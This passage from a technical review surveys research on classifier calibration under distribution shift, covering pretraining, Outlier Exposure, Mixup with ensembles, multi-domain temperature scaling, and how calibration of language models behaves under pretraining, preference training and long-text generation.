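The list of numbers that an encoder produces is called an embedding, and the linear layer sees nothing else. Lehmann and colleagues examined how embeddings change under distortion, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be the embedding of a clean image and the same row of $Y$ the embedding of its distorted version, after subtracting each column's average. In its basic form,

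$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the embeddings keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and it falls as the arrangement changes.

CKA averaged about 0.82 across the distortions for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs. The satellite encoders' embeddings changed less, but their accuracy fell at least as much. This is possible because CKA mainly reflects the directions in which embeddings vary most, and the information needed for the task may lie in other directions.

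For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first ranges from 0 to 100 and reflects how hilly the land is. The second is +1 for pasture and −1 for crops, and the linear layer multiplies it by 3 to get a score for pasture. A clear image of pasture has a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If cloud changes the second number to −1, the network answers "crops" with 95% confidence. The first number stays the same, so the overall arrangement of the embeddings barely changes.

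Several measurements fit this account. The satellite embeddings varied mostly along about 13 directions, compared with about 31 for the photograph group. Lehmann and colleagues also counted wrong answers made with over 90% confidence from embeddings that had moved more than the median distance. These made up about 14% of test images for satellite encoders and 6% for the others. Across all 15 combinations of distortion and severity, encoders whose embeddings changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE, although the correlation was statistically significant in only six.

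Panopticon is an exception. Its embeddings changed little, but it made the fewest of these confident errors, so stable embeddings are not enough to cause overconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis and point to another possible cause. Developers who pretrain on photographs often blur the images or change their colours during training, whereas developers of satellite encoders mostly crop, flip or mask them. The encoders pretrained on photographs may therefore have been trained on more distorted images.

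### Underconfidence that looks like robustness

The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) affects how ECE changes under shift. On ImageNetV2, a later dataset modelled on ImageNet, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three recent networks but rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones. The recent networks' ECE also fell as artificial distortions became stronger, even though the networks made more mistakes.

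Suppose a network has 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it is underconfident by 9 percentage points. If shift lowers its accuracy to 74% and its confidence to 70%, it is underconfident by 4 points. Its ECE improves because its accuracy fell more than its confidence. The same change would worsen the ECE of an overconfident network.

Temperature scaling removes this margin because, when fitted on ordinary pictures, it raises an underconfident network's confidence on all pictures, including distorted ones. It increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth grade of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a vision transformer on pictures at the highest grade of distortion, while a convolutional network behaves in the traditional way.

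| Network and task | ECE, clean | ECE, distorted | ECE after scaling, clean | ECE after scaling, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.225 |

The transformer's ECE halved under distortion, but its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.84 to 3.25, so its predictions became much worse. A low ECE alone would not show this. Ziomek and colleagues say the transformer was trained on ImageNet, which suggests that this pattern can arise without a broader pretraining dataset.

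Their own method, TrustMix, measures how far an input is from the training data and moves the prediction towards a cautious default as the distance grows. It lowered the transformer's ECE to 0.018 on clean pictures and 0.021 on distorted ones. The residual network's ECE on distorted pictures was still 0.192. The experiments show that calibration under shift can improve without worsening calibration on familiar data, but they do not compare pretraining datasets.

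The same margin may explain the good results of Swin-Tiny, one of Lehmann and colleagues' encoders pretrained on photographs. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images and the lowest at the third grade of cloud, where temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.069. Without Swin-Tiny, the photograph group's average ECE at that grade would still be only about 0.27, so this encoder does not explain the difference between the groups.

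The causes of the underconfidence are unclear. Hekler and colleagues suggest architecture, the scale and diversity of the pretraining data, and regularisation, but did not test them separately. Regularisation is a plausible cause because label smoothing, at a common strength of 0.1, sets the target for the correct class to about 0.9 when there are 1,000 classes. A network that matches these targets has about 90% confidence even on images it always classifies correctly.

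Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 to 109,309 images. The convolutional networks, old and new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four. When the researchers distorted pictures of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the earlier robustness came from how the networks were trained, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from their architecture.

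The ConvNeXt and BEiT models in the medical test were also pretrained, so pretraining alone did not preserve the pattern. The results suggest that either pretraining helps only when the final task resembles the pretraining data, or the last stage of training determines how confident a network is.

### Do larger pretraining datasets improve calibration?

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that larger networks and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. The main results of the 2021 paper do not support this claim. They cover accuracy, not calibration, and compare pretraining on ImageNet with no pretraining, so they cannot show the effect of a larger dataset. Wiles and colleagues also found no strict rule connecting a network's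 size with its performance.

The results from Wiles and colleagues are still relevant to the accuracy claim. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, and created three kinds of shift by controlling which combinations of features appeared in training. In a shape-recognition task, for instance, colour might predict shape in the training data but not in the test data, one colour might be rare in training, or one colour might be missing from training.

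Pretraining on ImageNet was among the best methods overall and gave large improvements on four datasets of simple shapes and objects, but it did not reliably help with tumour tissue or wildlife photographs. Foundation models had the overall advantage in Roschewitz and colleagues' audit, which includes both subjects. Both results can be right, because the foundation models had different pretraining and the audit measured calibration rather than accuracy alone.

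### Why the audits reach different results

Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, while Lehmann and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of pretraining. Lehmann and colleagues also tested an encoder with random filters. Its ECE was higher than that of any pretrained encoder, at 0.65 for the third grade of cloud and 0.92 for the third grade of noise. It was also less accurate on clean images, but its results agree with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that some pretraining is better than none. The results do not imply that more pretraining data, or data closer to the task, would be better still.

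The networks were also adapted to their tasks in different ways. Fine-tuning can change how an encoder represents an image, whereas a linear layer on a frozen encoder can only use the existing representation. Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune any encoders, so the satellite group's disadvantage might shrink or disappear with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning does not guarantee good calibration, as Hekler and colleagues' results on distorted skin images show.

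Finally, the shifts differ in kind and severity. A new scanner or hospital usually leaves the relevant features visible, while the heaviest simulated cloud covers the whole image. Under the mildest motion blur, the satellite and photograph groups had ECEs of 0.05 and 0.04, and large differences appeared only as the images became harder to recognise. Developers can learn more from the tests on real shifts if they expect a change of scanner, but they need to test on cloudy images if their system must work through cloud.

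## Experiments that add unrelated data to lower confidence

Extra data can show a network what does not belong to its task, so that it learns when to be unsure. The extra datasets in earlier sections mostly gave a network more examples of its task, or of images in general. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show why data from outside the task may be necessary in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it confidently labelled dogs as trucks. More pictures of cars and trucks might not help, because a network can separate those two classes without learning what distinguishes either from a dog.

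More task data can even make such inputs harder to recognise. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on planes, dogs and trucks and used its epistemic uncertainty to detect pictures of other things. Detection got worse as the training set grew. With enough examples, little uncertainty about the classifier's parameters remained, so epistemic uncertainty no longer distinguished the other pictures from the three training classes.

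### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced a widely used remedy in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The network trains on its usual labelled dataset and on a second dataset of outliers, which need no labels. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

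The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term is lowest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability. $\lambda$, which was 0.5 for images, sets how much the outliers count.

The network from the first section chooses between cat, dog and fox. The table compares its usual loss on a picture of a cat with the outlier term for a picture of a car, assuming it gives both pictures the same scores.

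| Scores | Probabilities | Usual loss, cat | Outlier term, car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Spreading the scores apart lowers the loss on the cat but raises it on the car. To get a low loss on both, the network has to learn to distinguish them, which temperature scaling cannot do.

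Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers this way, most for ten epochs. For the house-number and CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, with the standard 1,000 classes removed. The test outliers came from other sources, such as textures, random noise and scenes. In the table, AUC measures how well low confidence distinguishes outliers from familiar pictures, and false alarms are the share of familiar pictures that the system flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

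| Task | AUC before | AUC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy on familiar pictures. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26%.

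These gains are more convincing than those from pretraining. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found that pretraining on ImageNet made a Tiny ImageNet classifier slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar photographs. Outlier Exposure, which also used ImageNet pictures, raised the AUC from 70–77% to at least 97.9% on four collections of photographs. The two studies used different versions of ImageNet and different tests, but the contrast suggests that how a network uses extra data can matter as much as the data itself.

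### Calibration when half the inputs are outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration on test sets with equal numbers of familiar pictures and outliers. They counted every answer about an outlier as wrong, since none of the classes is correct. They applied temperature scaling, fitted on familiar pictures, to both versions of each network.

| Task | RMS calibration error, scaling only | RMS calibration error, scaling and Outlier Exposure |
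|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

The improvement could come entirely from the outliers. Suppose a network has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on familiar pictures, and 70% confidence on outliers. On the mixed test set, its average confidence is 82.5% and its accuracy is 47.5%, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. If outlier training lowers its confidence on outliers to 15%, overconfidence falls to 7.5 points with no change on familiar pictures. The results support the calibration claim for systems that receive many inputs outside their classes, but they provide little evidence about a known animal in an unusual photograph, where one of the answers is right.

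Even an ideal network would be slightly overconfident in this test, because its accuracy on outliers is zero but its softmax confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the minimum is 10%.

### Choosing the outliers

Variety matters for outliers too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100 and measured detection by average precision, on which guessing would score about 17%. Ten classes of outliers gave 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and further classes barely helped. Each class presumably added pictures as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain. However, 50,000 pictures from the much more varied web collection, as many as in the entire CIFAR-100 training set, did almost as well as a larger sample of that collection, which scored 90.5%. The more varied source therefore seems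 to have been better at equal size, though the sources differ in other ways.

The outliers used in training don't have to resemble those in the test. Photographs of natural scenes helped the house-number classifier to detect emojis and letters. Outliers that closely resemble the task's own data are much harder to detect. When the CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 pictures, its AUC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. When the Places365 classifier had to detect 69 types of scene that Places365 lacks, its AUC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

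Outliers from a general dataset can also be too different from the data in a specialised task. *RODEO* (2025) compares outliers from ImageNet with artificial outliers generated to suit each task. On CIFAR-10 the two did about equally well, with AUCs of 87.3% and 87.4%. On CT scans of the head, the ImageNet outliers gave 61.8% and the artificial ones 87.3%. In the 2018 experiments, artificial outliers did worse than real ones on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 89.6% against 97.2%. Better methods have since narrowed the gap. For an object detector in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), real outliers gave 90.2% and artificial ones 88.7%.

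*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested several methods on a practical task. A small residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, learned to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 ImageNet-style pictures of other things. The hardest test used flowers, which look most like leaves.

| Training | Uses outliers | Accuracy on leaves | AUC, cars | AUC, textures | AUC, flowers |
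|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | No | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "none of these" class | Yes | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Outlier Exposure was far better than the usual loss, but a threshold set to classify 95% of one group (leaves or flowers) correctly still misclassified 85% of the other. Letting the network reject each class separately achieved much of the same gain on flowers without outliers. Energy fine-tuning was more effective. It uses the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards, and trains the network to give familiar pictures large scores and outliers small ones.

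Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers. But it used the same 1,600 pictures as Outlier Exposure, so its near-perfect result needs another explanation. Perhaps the leaf photographs look so alike that the network learned to recognise the collection, as networks can learn to recognise a hospital from its X-rays. It might then reject a valid leaf photographed in another orchard. In a different test by Li and colleagues, an extra class worked only for outliers similar to those in training. A network trained to accept keyboards and porcupines and reject cups and skyscrapers could also reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

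### Foreign objects in street scenes

A driving system needs to detect which parts of an image it cannot recognise. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) trained networks to do this in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*. The familiar images came from two driving datasets, Cityscapes and Vistas (the Mapillary dataset in MSeg), with Vistas labels converted to Cityscapes' 19 classes. The outliers came from ImageNet.

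Outliers made up about half of each training batch. The researchers also shrank ImageNet objects to 5% of the size of a street picture and pasted them into it at random places. Pasting raised average precision at finding foreign objects in street scenes from 2.9% to 46.0%.

ImageNet also contains cabs and streetcars, and many of its backgrounds show roads and buildings, so some "outliers" belonged to the task. Using only the part of each picture inside the box around its main object removed much of this noise and raised segmentation accuracy (mean IoU) from 43.7% to 47.2%.

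The table compares ways of using the outliers for networks whose only driving dataset is Vistas. The first results column gives average precision at distinguishing street pictures from those in LSUN, a collection of other scenes. Guessing would get about 50%. The second column gives average precision at finding animals pasted into street scenes.

| Design | Whole outlier pictures | Pasted animals | Mean IoU on street scenes |
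|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers in training | 55.7% | 6.0% | 49.1% |
| Extra outlier class | 98.9% | 33.6% | 45.6% |
| Uniform predictions on outliers | 99.5% | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Separate output for outliers | 99.3% | 46.8% | 47.4% |

Every method of training with outliers greatly improved detection but made segmentation less accurate. Using a separate output reduced accuracy the least, because outliers did not affect the final layer that assigns the classes. Training for uniform predictions caused many false alarms at the borders between objects, where confidence is already low.

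Adding Cityscapes to Vistas raised average precision on pasted animals from 46.8% to 53.7% and mean IoU by about half a point, which is slight evidence for combining sources. Cityscapes alone worked poorly: mean IoU was 11.1%, and the network mistook many ordinary street pixels for outliers.

On the public WildDash benchmark, which also served as an unseen test for MSeg, the network with uniform predictions scored 42.7% overall and the one with a separate output scored 41.8%, compared with 39.0% for the best earlier published system. On pictures that do not belong to the task, the two networks scored 52.8% and 54.3%, and the best earlier system scored 43.6%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of outlier training, because the systems differ in design and Bevandić and colleagues also trained on WildDash's validation pictures. They measured segmentation and outlier detection, but not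 whether confidence matched accuracy.

### Lost confidence on valid inputs

A network trained to assign low confidence to outliers may also assign low confidence to valid images that look unusual. In the WildDash tests, overexposure reduced mean IoU by 35% for the network with a separate output and by 24% for the one with uniform predictions. Lens distortion reduced it by 22% and 7%, respectively. The network with the separate output tended to mark the whole of such images as outliers, although they showed ordinary streets.

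Li and colleagues found a similar drawback for whole pictures. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. The outliers improved detection on most tests, though not on handwritten digits. They also lowered accuracy by over 10% on valid pictures from other collections and on distorted ones. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell too, which conflicts with the 2018 results. The two studies used different outliers and network designs, and either difference could explain the conflict.

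The same conflict appears in newer models. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that tuning CLIP's text prompts improves outlier detection on the classes used for tuning. But detection gets significantly worse when the valid images come from other classes and styles. The paper attributes this to CLIP forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

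If most of the unusual inputs that users submit lie outside the task, low confidence is appropriate. But if most are valid inputs from a new camera or hospital, outlier training may send many of them to human review unnecessarily.

### Two corrections at once

Lowering confidence can go too far. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) showed this for Mixup in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. Mixup adds no outside data, but it also trains the network on pictures that call for less confidence. It blends two training pictures and their labels:

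$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat and a dog become a blurred overlay with the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".

Mixup improves the calibration of a single overconfident network, and so does averaging several networks. When Wen and colleagues combined the two methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose, but the combined networks were underconfident and worse calibrated than an ensemble without Mixup. For example, suppose a network has 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and each method lowers confidence by 5 points. Either method alone fixes the calibration, but using both lowers confidence to 85% while accuracy stays at 90% or rises. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in three kinds of ensemble. Label smoothing caused a similar problem, especially at high strengths.

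Their solution, CAMixup, checks each class on held-out data after every epoch and applies Mixup only to classes where the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10 it used Mixup for cats and dogs in over 80% of epochs, but for cars and ships in less than 10%. For one kind of ensemble it cut ECE to less than a fifth of the level with ordinary Mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The effects were much smaller on ImageNet, where ECE was 2.0% for the ensemble alone, 2.1% with Mixup and 1.5% with CAMixup.

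Outlier training could well interact with ensembles in the same way, since both lower confidence. A developer who combines them therefore needs to measure calibration again rather than assume the two improvements add up.

### A temperature for each source

Extra datasets can also help after training. Unrelated pictures of textures improved corrections for shifted data in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, but every input still had to share one compromise. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) instead use several sources of task data to choose a different temperature for each input, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. The method has three steps:

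1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on held-out examples from each source $k$.
2. Take the network's internal features $\psi(x)$ for each of these examples, and fit a linear formula $\psi(x)^\top\theta$ that predicts the temperature of its source.
3. For a new input, calculate the temperature from its features and divide the network's scores by it.

Suppose two hospitals have temperatures of 1.2 and 2.0, and the network gives an image scores of 4, 2 and 0. The first temperature gives a confidence of 0.82 and the second 0.67. If the image's features lie halfway between those of the two hospitals, the formula gives a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.73.

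The method needs labelled examples from every source, each marked with its source, during calibration, but only the input after that. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it leaves accuracy unchanged.

The table gives average ECE for a 50-layer residual network, measured on each source separately.

| Data | Known sources: one temperature | Known sources: predicted temperature | New sources: one temperature | New sources: predicted temperature |
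|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ImageNet pictures | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 9.8% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 11.6% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The gain was largest for the cell images, which came from separate laboratory experiments. This is some of the best evidence that using several sources can improve calibration at places that contributed no data. However, the sources were used to correct a network rather than to train one on all of them together. The predicted temperature was also slightly worse than a single temperature for a minority of the new sources.

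The new sources need to resemble the known ones. For the distorted pictures, Yu and colleagues calibrated on clean images and on the weakest and strongest grades of each distortion, then tested on the grades between them. Their theoretical bound grows with the distance between a new source and the closest mixture of known ones. Far from the known sources, a linear formula may not give a sensible temperature. The method also could not help with hospitals A and B in the earlier example, because their X-rays look alike.

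### Broad pretraining in place of outliers

Recent outlier-training tests by Shah and by Li and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network, which is small by current standards. For larger models, much work on outlier detection now relies on what the model learned in pretraining. CLIP, for example, can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of unrelated words. If the unrelated words fit better, the picture is probably an outlier.

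*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for NegLabel, a method of this kind, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones. Without any outlier pictures, NegLabel had an average AUC of 94.8% on four collections, ranging from 90.6% on textures to 99.7% on pictures of living things. The words replace the outlier dataset but have some of the same weaknesses. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) notes that such methods often depend on a careful choice of words or of substitute outliers.

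Closely related outliers are still difficult for the largest models to detect from confidence alone. Li and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They set each network's confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A 50-layer residual network also accepted 77% of the outliers, and the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on a huge collection of web images, accepted 56%.

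Broad pretraining may help partly because the networks have already seen the outliers. Among 54 released networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures than others of similar accuracy. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned to recognise the objects that were supposed to be unfamiliar in the test.

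## Language models trained on very broad text

Developers pretrain large language models on some of the broadest composite datasets, which combine web pages, books, code and other text. If breadth were enough to calibrate a network, these models should be well calibrated, but whether they are depends on which of their probabilities one checks.

Pretraining lowers the loss on next tokens, so only next-token calibration follows directly from it. A model's next-token probabilities are calibrated if tokens given a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model could write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". These start with different tokens but mean the same thing, so the model's confidence in that meaning is the total probability of every way to word it. A model can also state its confidence by writing "I am 90% sure", which it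 generates like any other text.

Base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, give well-calibrated probabilities for the next token. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to these probabilities in 45 released models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. The amount of text may explain this result just as well as its variety does, under the theory of Błasiok and colleagues.

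### Multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put a letter before each option of a multiple-choice question, so that the model could give its whole answer as a single token, such as "B". They tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, BIG-Bench (a large and varied collection of tasks) and several other sets. The largest models were well calibrated across these subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

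One broadly trained model can therefore be calibrated on many kinds of question, although Kadavath and colleagues had no narrowly trained model for comparison. Changing the question format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. However, within BIG-Bench, the models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

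For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false, which again takes one token. Its probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples, and less so without them. Larger models were better at this, as were models that first saw several of their own alternative answers.

Most people use models that have had further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to write responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but adjusting a single temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. RLHF had probably changed the models' overall confidence more than which answers they were surest of. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the other standard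 reference on how RLHF harms calibration on such questions.

### How next-token training can calibrate meanings

Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* samples 50 answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. If 35 answers amount to "Canberra", 12 to "Sydney" and 3 to "Melbourne", the model's answer is "Canberra", with 70% confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, answers with 70% confidence measured this way are right 70% of the time.

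Pretraining does not explicitly target this, so the paper proposes a three-step explanation. It proves the first step, which extends Błasiok and colleagues' theorem to meanings. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when raising or lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer, by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer, cannot reduce its loss. Suppose the model has 70% confidence on a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, brings the confidence down to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per answer.

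The second step is Błasiok and colleagues' assumption that training should already have found any such improvement that is easy to learn.

The remaining step asks when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first one. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning, given the text so far and a candidate for the next token. The adjustment then becomes

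$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times (1 - g + r g)$$

where $r$ is 6/7 divided by 4/3, or about 0.64. As a first token, "Canberra" has a $g$ of 1, so its probability falls by a seventh. "Sydney" has a $g$ of 0, so its probability rises by a third. "The" could open a sentence about either city. Its $g$ is 0.7, the same as before the model wrote anything, and its probability doesn't change.

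The calculation requires $g$ but not the correct answer. A base model should therefore be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. The researchers tested this on grade-school mathematics with five sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained a small LoRA add-on to output that distribution directly, and compared how well the add-on learned it to the model's calibration error. Models were well calibrated when the add-on could learn the distribution. The add-on could not learn it, and the models were not well calibrated, when they reasoned before answering or when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

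The broader test covers more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two question sets are on mathematics and two are on facts. Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

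### Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning

Cross-entropy is essential to this explanation because it is lowest at the true probabilities. A reward for correct answers lacks this property. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes "Canberra" 70% likely to be right and "Sydney" 30%. Giving each answer that often earns an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering "Canberra" earns 0.70. Maximising the reward therefore leads to 100% confidence with 70% accuracy.

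*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that many models with such training were indeed miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. The cleanest comparison starts with the base model Mistral-7B. A second model was made by training it further on example responses with cross-entropy loss, and a third by then training the second with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Only the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. All three had the same broad pretraining, so that breadth did not prevent the DPO model's miscalibration.

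The explanation also fails for step-by-step reasoning, but for a different reason. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so $g$ is not available at the first token. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were poorly calibrated and underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 are spread over different wrong answers, the most common answer is correct but confidence is only 60%. When that happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100%. When models given further training reasoned, they were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one.

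### Questions from many sources

Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the model's training distribution, and nobody pretrains a model on trivia questions alone. The paper therefore relies on an assumption about breadth, suggesting that pretraining text is so large and diverse that models behave as if they had trained on each test set. It does not extend this assumption to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where, by its account, poor calibration would not be surprising. Kadavath and colleagues found their models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but in a format that listed the correct answer among lettered options.

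The pretraining data can also be treated as a mixture of separate sub-distributions. A model is calibrated on two of them at once only if no adjustment, even one that differs between the two, would lower its loss. By the same reasoning as before, the model should meet this condition if it can predict its own distribution of answers and tell which sub-distribution a question belongs to.

The same condition applies to the two hospitals that print their own marks on X-rays. In text, spelling can serve as the mark. A pint is 568 ml in Britain and 473 ml in the United States, and a question with the spelling "millilitres" is probably British. Without such a clue, the model has the same problem as the network with unmarked X-rays.

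*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes its four question sets as easy to tell apart. Each prompt also included five solved examples from the same set, which should have made the set even easier to identify. Ordinary users rarely supply such examples, so the good results may not fully apply to their questions.

### Why errors accumulate in long texts

The results so far concern short answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied texts of up to 1,024 tokens. A language model is entropy-calibrated when

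$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\ln \hat p\,]}_{\text{entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\ln \hat p\,]}_{\text{loss}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability the model gives to a text. The left side measures the model's uncertainty as it writes, and the right side measures how badly it predicts what people wrote. Entropy above the loss corresponds to underconfidence, and the text tends to become incoherent. Entropy below the loss corresponds to overconfidence, and the text tends to repeat itself.

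Cao and colleagues gave base models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let them continue it. Entropy per token kept rising as the models wrote, even though their loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. A model can therefore be well calibrated for the next token of human text while its entropy still drifts upward on text it generates itself.

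The drift arises because a model is trained to predict the next token of text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including the poor ones. One odd token makes the context less like the training data, which makes further odd tokens more likely. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting an irreversible drift, about 10% of texts would have drifted after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000.

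Cao and colleagues use a simple model of this process to predict how much larger datasets help. In the model, a text derails when it includes a token that appeared only once in training. The frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $m$ training tokens, the chance of generating a token seen only once is then proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because the added text also brings new words that appear only once.

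The measurements roughly agree with this. The table compares the predicted exponents with the measured exponents that relate the models' calibration error to their number of parameters. Llama 2 and Pythia are the older families, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are the newer ones.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
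| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Program code | 1.5 | −0.33 | About −0.2 | About −0.35 |

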